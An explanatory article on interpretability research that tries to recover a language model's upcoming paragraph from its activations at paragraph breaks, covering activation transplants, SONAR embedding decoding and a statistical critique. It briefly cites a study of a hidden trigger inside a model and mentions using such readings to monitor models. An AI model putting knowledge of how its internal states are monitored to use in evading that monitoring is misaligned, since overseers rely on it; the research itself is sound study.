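# Reading the Next Paragraph from a Language Model's Activations at Paragraph Breaks

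## What is recorded at a paragraph break, and why it might foretell the next paragraph

A large language model is a neural network that continues text in small steps. When it finishes a paragraph, one of these steps produces little more than a blank line. The network's internal state at that step exists before any word of the next paragraph is written. Since 2024, a handful of researchers have recorded that state and tried to recover from it what the model will write next. Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, copied the state into an otherwise empty context and let the model continue from there. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *PARASCOPES*, repeated this with a different model and added a second method, which translates the state into a vector that represents the meaning of a passage.

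Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) work in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Their research could help with monitoring, since an overseer who could read the next paragraph before the model wrote it could step in. They mention this use but leave it to future work.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are numbered pieces of text produced by a separate program called the tokenizer. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In an example from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), the tokenizer of OpenAI's early model GPT-2 splits "Tokenization" into tokens 30,642 and 1,634, while "is" with the space before it becomes token 318. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.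 The pick is usually a random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Both paragraph papers set temperature to a low 0.3, so repeated runs from the same context tend to be similar.

Inside the model every token has a vector of its own, the residual stream. In models such as Llama and Gemma it starts as an entry in a lookup table, the same for every occurrence of the token, and each layer then adds to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified:

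h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_ℓ(attention) + Δ_ℓ(feed-forward)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. The feed-forward term comes from a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector and uses a single matrix to convert it into probabilities for the next token. The last-layer vector therefore has to contain a prediction of the next token, a constraint that applies less directly to earlier layers.

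Attention is the only operation that carries information from one token's stream to another's, which *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates with parallel rivers. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head computes three vectors from every token's stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns these scores into weights, and passes on the values in proportion to the weights. Because a token receives nothing from later tokens, only the newest one can draw on the entire text so far. For this reason, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) begins its study of a hidden trigger at the last position.

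Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes for a token. Here the word usually means the residual stream, at one layer or at all of them. GPT-J-6B, an open model, has 28 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so the residual stream of one token after every layer is about 115,000 numbers.

### Reading and comparing activations

The most common way to read activations is to train a probe, a small and often linear classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation. If the probe is accurate, the property can be recovered from the activation, but the model itself may not use that information.

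Activation patching is an intervention in which a researcher runs the model on one text, saves an activation, and writes it over the corresponding activation while the model processes another text. If the output changes accordingly, the saved activation contained information that the later computation could use.

To judge whether a recovered paragraph resembles the real one, researchers need a measure that tolerates different wording. They use text embeddings: a separate model converts each passage into a vector of fixed length, and passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

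cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and is near 0 when they have little in common. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a smaller distance means a closer match. The 2024 paper reports distances, and the 2025 paper reports similarities.

### Why the paragraph break is a good place to look

A double newline has almost no meaning of its own. It enters the network as the same vector whether the text is about migraines or crowdfunding, so any difference between two such tokens in higher layers must come from attention to earlier text. By contrast, detecting migraines with a probe at the word "migraine" shows very little, because the word's own embedding already carries that meaning.

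The break is also convenient because one topic ends there and another often begins, so researchers can check whether a reading matches the new topic or only echoes the old one. The new paragraph does not exist yet, but the model is about to predict its first token, so the last-layer vector at the break necessarily contains some information about that paragraph, and a good deal if it opens with "Astrophysics". Results should therefore be judged by how much the activations contain beyond that first token.

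There is some independent evidence that information collects at punctuation. *SepLLM* (2024) found that separators such as commas and full stops receive higher attention scores than nouns or verbs, and hypothesized that a separator compresses the segment before it. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence from experiments that set the activations of chosen tokens to zero while a model answered questions. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, performance stayed high when almost every token was zeroed but the full stops and question marks were kept, and it collapsed when only the full stops and question marks were zeroed. The effect was more limited in other models, with punctuation sufficient only in the first and last layers of DeepSeek and in layers 12, 15 and 17 of Gemma. Newlines also carry computed information, and *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026)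 describes features at newline tokens that track the width of the line, counted in characters from one newline to the next.

All of this concerns text the model has already processed. A summary of the last paragraph is useful for writing the next one, but it is not a forecast, and an observer may have trouble telling a summary from a forecast.

Pochinkov and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of the paragraph boundary inside Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 42 layers. They asked it to write about one topic and then about another, using 20 pairs of topics and 50 texts per pair. Averaged over these 1,000 texts, tokens attended almost exclusively to earlier tokens in their own paragraph. In the first 18 layers, the attention outputs grew more alike within a paragraph and less alike between the two paragraphs. This distinction faded from about layer 30, which they conjecture is because the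 two paragraphs had much the same overall form. If the second paragraph draws so little on the first, information about the new topic plausibly enters at the break. However, the prompt named both topics, so a few attention heads could still retrieve the second topic from it after the break, with too little total weight to show in the averages.

### How tokenizers treat the double newline

The double newline is not always its own token. In *Multi-task LLMs for Bug Classification* (2026), researchers trying to label individual lines of code found that every tokenizer they tested repeatedly merged newlines with other characters, sometimes several newlines at once.

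Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, merges a full stop and the double newline after it into one token. The tokenizer first cuts text into chunks. The splitting rule in the documentation for PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, keeps a run of punctuation in the same chunk as any newlines that follow, which allows them to merge. Gemma 2 keeps the full stop and the double newline separate. According to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), the Gemma tokenizer's list of merges starts with merges of consecutive newlines, apparently added by hand, so runs of newlines form their own tokens.

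Llama 3 merges the final punctuation and the double newline into one token, so a single vector covers the end of the sentence and the end of the paragraph. This token is also a little less neutral than a bare double newline, since a colon merged with a blank line already hints that a list may follow. In Gemma 2 the full stop and the double newline are separate tokens, so a researcher can record both and compare them. Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) did most of their work on Llama 3.2 3B but switched to Gemma 2 9B for this comparison. They count any stretch of text between double newlines as a paragraph, including a heading on its own line. The term paragraph-break token refers to the token that contains the double newline, whether alone or merged with punctuation.

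### The Decodability Hypothesis

People mean different things when they ask whether a language model plans what it will write, so Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) use a definition they can test. Under their Decodability Hypothesis, a model plans at a given scale X, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document, if "information about scale-X content is decodable from activations prior to being generated". This definition does not specify a mechanism or imply planning in the human sense. They chose the paragraph because a model that stays on topic presumably needs some representation of what is coming, and because the double newline is a natural point at which to intervene.

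Probes have two weaknesses. The first is that a complex probe may output a plan that the activations do not contain. Suppose the activations contain only a summary of an article on student debt that has so far covered types of loan and the consequences of default. A powerful probe trained on many such articles could learn that advice on responsible borrowing tends to come next, and predict it even though the model had computed no such plan. The second weakness is that a failed probe proves little, because the plan may exist in a form that the probe cannot extract, which is more likely when the probe is kept simple to avoid the first problem.

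The 2025 paper's formal definition requires only that a decoder reconstruct future content better than chance, and a summary of the preceding text would be enough for that. Elsewhere, the paper requires the decoder to outperform baselines that have no access to the model's internal representations. This stricter requirement is more useful because it distinguishes a forecast inside the model from one that any attentive reader could make from the text. Even if a decoder meets it, the model may not use the information that the decoder reads.

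Nicky Pochinkov, the first author of both papers, distinguishes explicit from implicit steering in a longer account of the work, *ParaScopes: Do Language Models Plan the Upcoming Paragraph?* A model steers explicitly if it represents some later state of the text and reliably heads back towards it after a disturbance. It steers implicitly if it follows well-learned formulas from one state to the next, so a disturbance may change where the text goes. Decoding the next paragraph's topic from the activations isn't enough to show which kind of steering the model is doing. If a model always wrote about costs after benefits, a probe could read "costs" at the break whether or not the model represented a goal.

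### Forerunners

Attempts to read ahead from a single internal state began at the scale of tokens. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a hidden state from one layer of GPT-J-6B encodes later tokens as well as the next one. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and the state at "in" might already point to "York" and "City" as well as "New". The researchers trained linear maps from the state to later tokens. They also moved the state into an unrelated prompt, such as a request to hear more about something, to see whether the model would then produce "New York City". The best method used a prompt of ten artificial tokens trained to draw the information out. It recovered the model's own later tokens with more than 48% accuracy at the best layers. A bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it, reached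 20.1% on the token after next. Accuracy on these later tokens peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy on the immediate next token peaked at the last layer.

These figures come from favourable conditions. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and when they tested for "York" they supplied "New". They looked at most four tokens ahead. Accuracy on the token after next also varied with the model's confidence, from 26% where it was least confident to 95% where it was most confident.

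A later test suggests that such readings quickly become less accurate further ahead in the text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and trained linear probes at every layer to predict the token k steps ahead. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. With 1,000 passages for training, the probes may have missed information that was present in the activations. More importantly, the exact word eight tokens ahead is often an "of" or a "the", which nobody could predict even with perfect knowledge of the subject. The result is therefore evidence against reading sentences verbatim from one activation, but much weaker evidence against reading topics.

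Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, developed a general method for translating hidden states into text by moving them between prompts. The researcher takes a state from one prompt and patches it into a second prompt, worded to encourage the model to express what the state contains. The two prompts can run on different models. To decode a single word, for example, the researcher can use a second prompt that shows a few tokens, each repeated. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched in states from successive layers at the last token of "Alexander the Great", the output moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. On twelve tasks of factual and commonsense reasoning, patching beat trained probes in six and did about as well in five, without any training data. *Future Lens* is a special case of the method, in which the state stays in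 the same model and goes back in at the layer it came from.

Their main caveat is that the layers after the patch can add information of their own, so the output does not prove that the patched activation contained all the information in the output. This applies directly to paragraphs, since a fluent paragraph on solar panels may have come from an activation that held little more than "alternative energy". Patching does guarantee that the output gets no information from the source text except through that activation.

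The paragraph experiments grew out of a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms small teams around research questions in AI safety. Pochinkov called for applicants in 2023 in *Research Agenda: Modelling Trajectories of Language Models*, which proposed predicting the longer course of a model's output, whereas most work predicted the next token. The project would summarize outputs as chains of themes and predict the chain from activations. A mock-up that started from a recipe's title and some of its ingredients gave a 99% probability that the next theme would be an ingredient list, and then 75% for cooking instructions.

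In *BEYOND TOKENS IN LANGUAGE MODELS*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) first studied genre. They had the open model Mistral-7B write texts from 669 prompts, then used GPT-4 to split the texts into 3,914 chunks with labels such as narrative, speech and code. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each chunk and trained simple classifiers to predict genre from the averages. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1). The best score was 0.71 on CORE, an existing collection of web texts with eight broader and more similar categories.

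As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights. This copy has learned nothing about language, so a probe that succeeds on it must rely on something simpler, presumably that code and fairy tales contain different words. Probes on the trained model scored better on both datasets, which the researchers take as evidence of real representations. But the gap was surprisingly small, and they came to suspect that the probes relied more on spurious correlations than on meaning. A positive gap shows only that training added some information beyond word counts. The probes also classified text that the model had already read in full, which is much easier than predicting what comes next.

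When the team tried to forecast, the results were disappointing. They gave Mistral 100 tokens from the Pile, had it generate 20 more, and trained predictors to use the activations from the first 100 to predict either the activation at the 120th token or a summary of the activations over the 20 new tokens. They tried small neural networks, transformers and fine-tuned language models, with several ways of compressing the input. The predictions hardly varied from one text to another, which happens when a predictor trained to minimize average error has little useful information and so gives a typical answer. Predictions from sentence embeddings instead of activations only faintly matched the true continuations, and a deeper network had a lower error than a single layer but produced predictions that looked less specific. The 2024 experiment at paragraph breaks needed no trained predictor, because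 the model itself turned the activation back into text.

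## Transplanting the paragraph-break activation into an empty context

To make a transplant, researchers let a model write two paragraphs, save its activations at the break between them, and copy them into a second run of the same model that starts with no text. If the second run produces text about the subject of the original second paragraph, that subject must have come from the saved activations or from chance.

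### The procedure

1. The researchers ask the model for two paragraphs on different topics. Pochinkov and colleagues (2024) used the wording "Tell me about topic 1 in k words", followed by the same request for topic 2, and told the model to leave out headings and extra comments.
2. They find the double newline between the two paragraphs and save the activations of that token at every layer.
3. They start a new run of the same model on an empty prompt. It consists of the special token that opens every text and a double newline.
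4. While the model processes this second double newline, they overwrite its activations at every layer with the saved ones.
5. They let the model write on from there. In the 2025 version, Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) stopped it after at most 128 tokens.

The 2024 paper describes copying each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs, while the 2025 paper describes overwriting the residual stream. The residual stream is the running sum of those outputs, so the two versions should have almost the same effect.

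Earlier studies transplanted one layer at a time into prompts that had some content. An empty prompt has no topic that could leak into the output, but it also doesn't help bring out information that is only faintly present. Pal and colleagues note that a failed transplant doesn't prove the information is missing from a state, because it may only be less prominent. They trained their artificial prompts for this reason, which neither paper on paragraph breaks did.

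### What can pass through one token

When the model writes its second paragraph normally, the attention heads at each new token can attend to the prompt, the first paragraph and the break. In the empty context, they can attend only to the start token, the break and whatever the model has written since. The start token is the same in every run and contains nothing about the topic, so information from the original text can reach later tokens only through the break.

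It comes in the form of keys and values. Each attention head in layer ℓ computes them from the vector that the layer below has produced for the break token. Leaving out normalization, this is

k_ℓ = W_K h_(ℓ−1)

v_ℓ = W_V h_(ℓ−1)

where W_K and W_V are fixed matrices belonging to that head. The key affects how much weight a later token gives to the break, and the value is what the later token then receives. Because the vectors h are copies from the original run, the break offers a later token at layer 20 the same information that it would have offered at layer 20 in the original text. This is why the researchers copy every layer. If they overwrote only layer 20, the layers below it would still have the keys and values of an empty text, and the layers above would have to compute new ones with almost nothing to attend to.

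No attention head uses the vector that comes out of the last layer, h_L. The model uses it only to compute the probabilities of the next token, which, again without normalization, are

p = softmax(W_U h_L)

Here W_U is the matrix that converts a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The saved activations from the last layer determine the probabilities for the first new token, and those from the lower layers supply keys and values to all the tokens after it.

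The transplant also changes how prominent the break is. An attention head's weights add up to 1. In the original text, they are spread over the break and every token of the prompt and the first paragraph, but in the empty context they are spread over only the break, the start token and a few new tokens. Information that later tokens would barely have picked up from the break in the original run may therefore dominate the transplanted one. A successful transplant shows that the activation contains information in a form the model can use, but not that the model relied on it when it wrote the original paragraph.

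### The 2024 experiment

Pochinkov and colleagues (2024) presented the experiment at MINT, a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The originals were the 1,000 two-topic texts described above, which Gemma 2 9B wrote from 20 prompts, 50 texts per prompt. For comparison, they produced a transplanted version and three baseline versions. Generating all five kinds of text took 24 hours on two graphics cards.

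Their earlier finding that tokens attend almost exclusively to their own paragraph is based on averages, which can hide exceptions. They summed the attention weights of all heads in each layer and averaged over layers and texts, after discarding a few texts in which the model had blended the two topics or otherwise ignored the format. In *modelling trajectories interim results*, the AI Safety Camp team reports attention maps for about two texts, in which some layers clearly attended across paragraphs while others stayed local.

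Pochinkov and colleagues compared the transplanted paragraphs with the originals using a text embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2. According to Spark NLP's *all-mpnet-base-v2 from sentence-transformers OpenVINO* (2025), the model turns a sentence or short paragraph into 768 numbers and by default drops everything after the first 384 word pieces. The simplest baseline was text that Gemma generated from the empty prompt with no transplant.

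They first mapped the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. The original texts formed a cluster for each prompt, and the transplanted texts fell close to their own prompt's cluster. Texts from the empty prompt were scattered at random. From this they concluded that the break contains a lot of information about the coming paragraph, even though that paragraph has a different topic from the one before.

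### The first-token leak

The transplant can easily do better than an empty prompt because it includes the last layer. If the original second paragraph begins with "Astrophysics", the last-layer vector at the break probably gives that word a high probability, and copying the vector makes the second run likely to begin with it too. Any competent language model could then write a passable paragraph on astrophysics, even if the copied activations contained nothing else.

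Pochinkov and colleagues (2024) saw the problem and gave the baseline similar help. In their revealed-token baselines, the model receives the empty prompt plus the first token (neutral1) or first two tokens (neutral2) of the true second paragraph, and writes the rest itself. The table gives the distance of each kind of text from the original paragraph.

| What the model received | Mean cosine distance to the original | Standard deviation |
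|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.973 | 0.06 |
| Empty prompt and one revealed token | 0.616 | 0.293 |
| Empty prompt and two revealed tokens | 0.303 | 0.239 |
| Transplanted activations | 0.214 | 0.210 |

The baseline with one revealed token comes closest to matching the leak. If anything, this baseline has a slight advantage, because it contains the original paragraph's actual first token, while the transplant contains only the probabilities and may begin with another word. The transplanted texts were still much closer to the originals, at 0.214 against 0.616. Some of this difference may be due to format. A single word such as "Alternative" could open a list or a song title, while the saved activations may also indicate that a plain explanatory paragraph should follow. But it would be surprising if format accounted for most of a difference as large as 0.4.

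The transplant does only slightly better than revealing the first two tokens. It lowers the distance by 0.759 relative to the empty prompt, and two tokens alone achieve 88% of that reduction. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that most of the information, though not all, seems to be in the first two tokens. This is partly a result of their prompts. A model asked to explain renewable energy in a few words, without a heading, tends to open with "Renewable energy", which is nearly the whole topic. Telling the model never to name its subject would have made both the leak and the revealed tokens less informative, and so would have tested the rest of the activation better.

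For the transplanted texts, the standard deviation of the distances is about as large as the mean. Since a cosine distance cannot fall below zero, the distribution must be lopsided, probably because most of the texts were very close to the original and a minority were far from it. The 2024 paper does not report the distance between two paragraphs written by the model from the same full original prompt. That distance would not be zero, because the wording changes from one sample to the next, so it is hard to tell how much room for improvement 0.214 leaves.

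Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) extended the baseline to one, five and ten revealed tokens. They dropped examples in which these made up more than half of the paragraph, since the baseline would otherwise have contained most of the answer. The baseline's similarity to the original levelled off at around 20 tokens, and revealing as many as 100 made no substantial difference. They also mention two possible distortions. Embedding models give too much weight to the first few tokens of a text, and a model that sees a short paragraph out of context may carry on where it would otherwise have stopped. The extra weight on openings favours both transplants and revealed-token texts when they start with the right words, so it distorts a comparison between those two less than a comparison of either with the empty prompt.

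The same number of revealed tokens can also give different amounts of information. The two words "Renewable energy" reveal a paragraph's topic, but the longer opening "In conclusion, the concept of" does not. One of the randomly chosen examples in the 2025 paper, from the smaller model Llama 3.2 3B, begins with that longer opening and then discusses meritocracy. The transplanted version begins the same way but discusses nothingness. Another original describes a poetry conference in Toronto. Its transplant also describes a conference, but with placeholders for the year, place and field. In both cases the activations conveyed the kind of paragraph and some of its opening, but not its subject.

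In a later experiment that combined layers from two texts, the last layer by itself shifted the similarity by about 0.1.

### Partial successes and failures

Pochinkov and colleagues (2024) also tried harder topics to see whether the paragraph-break activation contained more than the next word or two. They looked at dozens of examples without running the full experiment, so these cases show what is possible but not how common it is. It seemed to them that the activation contains only enough information for part of such a topic.

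One original paragraph began by calling alternative energy storage a crucial topic. All three transplanted versions began with "Alternative energy sources are becoming increasingly" and went on to solar panels and wind, but none mentioned storage, the more specific half of the topic. "Alternative" could have come from the last layer, and "energy" is a likely word to follow it, particularly if the lower layers contained something about energy.

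The transplants did worse on the prompt about recent findings in astrophysics. The original text began with "Astrophysics". The transplanted versions all began with "Recent", which is a plausible opening for that topic, so the copied last layer presumably gave it a fair probability. Two continued with advancements in artificial intelligence, and the third with the use of AI in healthcare. In the original context, the model would almost certainly have continued "Recent advancements in" with astrophysics. In the empty context, it produced what is probably its most common continuation of those words. The same output would have looked like a success if the prompt had asked for a paragraph on AI. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warned of this danger, that the computation after a patch can add information the patched activation did not contain.

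The third case is stranger, and more useful for the question of what lies beyond the first token. The topic was renewable energy sources, and the original opened with those words. All three transplanted versions opened with a caution beginning "It is important to note that". In two of them, a disclaimer about professional advice ran for more than 20 words before a new sentence began with "Renewable energy sources are becoming increasingly popular". The third turned to AI in healthcare, the same subject that had replaced astrophysics.

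The first token in these texts was "It", and neither that token nor the rest of the disclaimer hints at renewable energy. The most natural explanation for the two versions that returned to the topic is that later tokens got it from the keys and values of the break. This makes the case better evidence against a pure first-token leak than many ordinary successes, in which the opening words already contain the topic. The opening "It" is also puzzling, because an exact copy of the last layer should have made "Renewable" the likely first word, as it was in the original. Pochinkov and colleagues call the case very unusual and do not explain it.

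### One thousand texts from twenty prompts

The claim that the transplant beats two revealed tokens depends on a difference of 0.089 in mean distance. Pochinkov and colleagues (2024) tested this difference with a t-test and reported t = −8.79 and p = 3.19 × 10⁻¹⁸. A t statistic is the difference between two means divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary across repeats of the experiment with new samples. More independent observations give a smaller standard error, so the result depends heavily on what counts as an independent observation.

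The published figures show what Pochinkov and colleagues counted. With 1,000 texts in each group, the usual formula for unpaired samples gives

SE = √((0.239² + 0.210²) / 1000) ≈ 0.0101

t = (0.214 − 0.303) / 0.0101 ≈ −8.8

This matches the reported value apart from rounding, so the test evidently treated all 1,000 texts as independent. But each group of 50 came from one prompt and had the same second topic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that a language model's answers to the same question are not independent draws, so pooling them gives a wrong standard error. If the scores within each group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as one observation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles repeated answers by resampling whole groups instead of single answers.

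The following is a worst-case calculation that does not appear in the 2024 paper. It keeps the published means and spreads but assumes that the 50 texts from a prompt tell us no more than one text would, which leaves 20 independent units:

SE = √((0.239² + 0.210²) / 20) ≈ 0.071

t = (0.214 − 0.303) / 0.071 ≈ −1.25

A difference of this size would turn up by chance about one time in five, even if the two methods were equally good.

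The truth is probably somewhere between −1.25 and −8.79. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for intermediate cases, the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of texts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the scores of texts from the same prompt. The variance is multiplied by this factor, so t is divided by its square root. With 50 texts per prompt, the reported t would shrink to about −3.6 if ρ were 0.1 and to about −1.7 if ρ were 0.5. The absolute value of t stays above the usual threshold of about 2 only if ρ is below roughly 0.37.

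We can't calculate ρ from the published averages, but it is probably fairly high. The texts cluster by prompt in the t-SNE map. All three transplants on energy storage failed in the same way, and two of the three on astrophysics were nearly identical, though the renewable-energy transplants included both hits and a miss. The low temperature could also raise ρ. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can turn variation between answers to one question into variation between questions, which extra answers to the same questions cannot average out.

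Pairing could have the opposite effect. The transplants and the baselines used the same 20 prompts, and a topic that is hard to recover from two tokens may also be hard to recover from the activations. Testing the difference within each prompt would remove that shared difficulty, and Miller recommends such paired tests wherever possible. Even with only 20 units, the advantage over two tokens would be significant at the 5% level if the two methods' results were correlated at about 0.65 or more across prompts. The 2024 paper does not report that correlation.

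*Where's the Plan?* shows how to analyse this kind of design. In one experiment, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui used five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and computed their error margins by resampling whole pairs. At a single layer, the success rate of their intervention ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, which shows how much can depend on the choice of prompts. Even this method would be somewhat unreliable for the 2024 experiment, which had only 20 prompts. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for such corrections, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Generating more texts from the same prompts would hardly help, but 200 topic pairs with five texts each could settle the question with the same amount of computation.

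The comparison with one revealed token is much more reliable. The same worst-case calculation with 20 units gives a t of about −5.0, so the transplant conveyed more than the first token even on the most pessimistic reading of the data. It remains uncertain whether the transplant conveyed more than the first two tokens.

### The prompt had already named the second topic

A larger difficulty is that the recovered information may not reflect planning. Pochinkov and colleagues set out to test how far a model has planned a paragraph at its start, but their prompt told the model what the second paragraph should be about, so attention could have copied the topic from the prompt at the break. Anyone who read the prompt could also have named the topic without looking at the activations. The experiment therefore cannot satisfy the stricter form of the Decodability Hypothesis, which requires a decoder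 to do better than baselines with no access to the model's internal state.

The transplant does show that some information about the topic is already in the activations at the break. If the model had left it all in the prompt for later tokens to look up, the transplant would have conveyed little beyond the first word. The information may be there only because the model needed it to predict that word. To predict that a paragraph will begin with "Astrophysics", the model has to determine at the break that astrophysics comes next, and the layers that do this also produce the keys and values that later tokens use. The result is consistent with both this explanation and a representation formed for the paragraph as a whole.

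Pochinkov and colleagues (2024) deliberately made the second paragraph unrelated to the first, so that if the text generated after the transplant matched the second paragraph, it could not be repeating what the model had just written. They acknowledge that such abrupt changes may not represent realistic writing, and that they tested only one model. In an ordinary article, where paragraphs share a subject, they say it would be harder to separate information retained from earlier text from information about the coming paragraph. When Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) repeated the transplant with Llama 3.2 3B, on varied texts whose prompts gave a title and a vague list of topics, the transplant scored slightly below the baseline with five revealed tokens.

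## Translating the activation into a text embedding and back into words

In a transplant, the model under study writes the text, with only a saved activation as context. The second method in Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) uses a different model, SONAR, to write the text. The researchers train an embedding map to predict a text embedding of the next paragraph from the activations at the paragraph break, and SONAR converts the predicted embedding into words. They call the method TAE (text autoencoder) ParaScope or SONAR ParaScope.

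### How SONAR works

A text autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns a passage into a vector of fixed length, and a decoder, which turns the vector back into nearly the same passage. *SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) describes one built at Meta and the French institute Inria for translation between 200 languages.

SONAR's encoder is a 24-layer transformer that outputs one vector per token. SONAR averages these into a single vector of 1,024 numbers, from which a 24-layer decoder writes a text token by token. The decoder in an ordinary translation model can attend to the vector of every source token, but SONAR's decoder can attend only to the average, so it has to guess any detail that the average doesn't preserve.

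A text embedding can preserve a surprising amount of a sentence's detail. When Duquenne and colleagues encoded and decoded a long sentence about Dr. Ehud Ur, a professor of medicine in Halifax, Nova Scotia, the output kept his name, university and role at the Canadian Diabetes Association. The changes were small: "chair" became "chairman", "cautioned" became "warned" and "early days" became "early stages".

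SONAR paraphrases because its training puts meaning ahead of wording. The loss, which training tries to minimize, has three terms:

L = L_translation + 0.1 · L_distance + 0.01 · L_denoising

The first term rewards the decoder for producing a correct translation. The second is the squared distance between the embeddings of a sentence and its translation, which pulls the two together. The third rewards the decoder for restoring a sentence from a corrupted copy. Its weight is very low because combining translation with plain copying at full weight left translations of the same sentence without similar embeddings. When Duquenne and colleagues trained a model this way, it reproduced its input almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 94.6 averaged over the 200 languages. (BLEU measures overlap in word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, so it penalizes paraphrase.) But in a search test with deliberately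 misleading alternatives, its error rate was 65.7%, against 15.2% for the final SONAR. The final version scores only 41.7 on copying, even after extra training of the decoder.

An embedding that mostly represents meaning is probably a better target for predicting the next paragraph than one that records every word. The paragraph's exact wording is partly random, so no map could predict an embedding that recorded all of it.

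Paragraphs are longer than the sentences SONAR was mainly built for. SONAR accepts up to 512 tokens, according to *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, an online survey of such models that includes some informal tests. In one test, SONAR reproduced two whole paragraphs almost word for word, but it swapped the languages in a remark that one can embed a text in French and decode it in English. According to the discussion below the survey, reconstruction seemed to get worse beyond about 250 characters in experiments for Meta's Large Concept Model, which predicts SONAR vectors sentence by sentence. All five original paragraphs printed in the 2025 paper are longer than that, so some errors in the decoded text may come from SONAR itself.

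### Why an ordinary embedding model would not do

Most embedding models, including the one used to compare texts in the 2024 experiment, have only an encoder. A researcher could still train a map to predict their embeddings and then look for the existing paragraph whose embedding is closest to the prediction. That would show whether the map had found roughly the right region, but the retrieved paragraph would contain details unrelated to the activations. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), which presents SONAR's successor, likewise notes that when a language model predicts embeddings, the predictions must at some stage be turned into readable text.

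Researchers can train a decoder for an embedding model that lacks one. The survey describes Vec2Text, a 2023 method that guesses a text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the target embedding and revises the guess, for up to 50 rounds. On embeddings from an OpenAI model, it exactly recovered 60% of 32-token texts but only 8% of texts of up to 128 tokens. Those embeddings came from real texts, whereas a predicted embedding contains errors, and a method that revises its text to match the embedding would presumably reproduce them.

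*Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* also compares three decoders on one short paragraph that names the three models and gives the sizes of their vectors. SONAR reproduced it almost perfectly. A modified version of Google's T5 model renamed one of the models "TomatoBox", and Vec2Text, run without its rounds of revision, changed "dimensions" to "bytes". The gap was wide enough to make SONAR the obvious choice, although a single paragraph is hardly a benchmark.

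### The training pairs

To train the map, Pochinkov and colleagues needed many pairs of a paragraph-break activation and the paragraph that followed. They started with passages from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, turned each passage into a request of the form "Write a [type], titled [name]", followed by an approximate length and one or two sentences on what to cover. They told Gemma to keep the topics very vague. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct then answered the requests. Splitting a million answers at the double newlines gave about ten million paragraphs.

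Because Llama wrote the answers itself, the next paragraph is one that it was likely to write. If they had skipped the second step and recorded Llama's activations while it read the original web pages, a human author's next paragraph might have been one that Llama would never have chosen, and even a perfect reading of Llama's state would not have predicted it. The web pages still provide a variety of subjects, which Pochinkov had struggled to get in earlier datasets.

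The target for each pair is the SONAR encoder's embedding of the following paragraph. Headings also count as paragraphs, so a map can get somewhat closer to the target by predicting that a heading comes next, even if it predicts nothing about the heading's subject.

### From activations to a predicted embedding

The input is not the residual stream itself but what each part of the later layers adds to it. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part, and its vectors have 3,072 numbers. Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) take the outputs of both parts in the last 12 layers, which makes 24 sub-layers and

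24 × 3,072 = 73,728

input numbers per paragraph break. The separate outputs contain more than their sum, since the map can give an attention output in layer 20 a different weight from a feed-forward output in layer 27. Whatever the first 16 layers computed is available only if later layers pass it on. In an earlier blog post on the experiments, Pochinkov reports that leaving out the first half of the layers made almost no difference to the results, or slightly improved them, and sped up training.

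These inputs include the last layer, so the first-token leak affects this method too. For example, a map can learn that paragraphs opening with "Astrophysics" tend to have embeddings in a certain region.

Different dimensions of the activations vary by very different amounts. Pochinkov and colleagues put them on a common scale by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

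z_j = (x_j − μ_j) / σ_j

They estimated the means and standard deviations from the first 10,000 texts, which contain about 100,000 paragraph breaks. These breaks yield over seven billion numbers, so they used Welford's algorithm, which updates the estimates one example at a time without keeping all the data in memory.

The map itself is as simple as a trained map can be:

ê = W z + b

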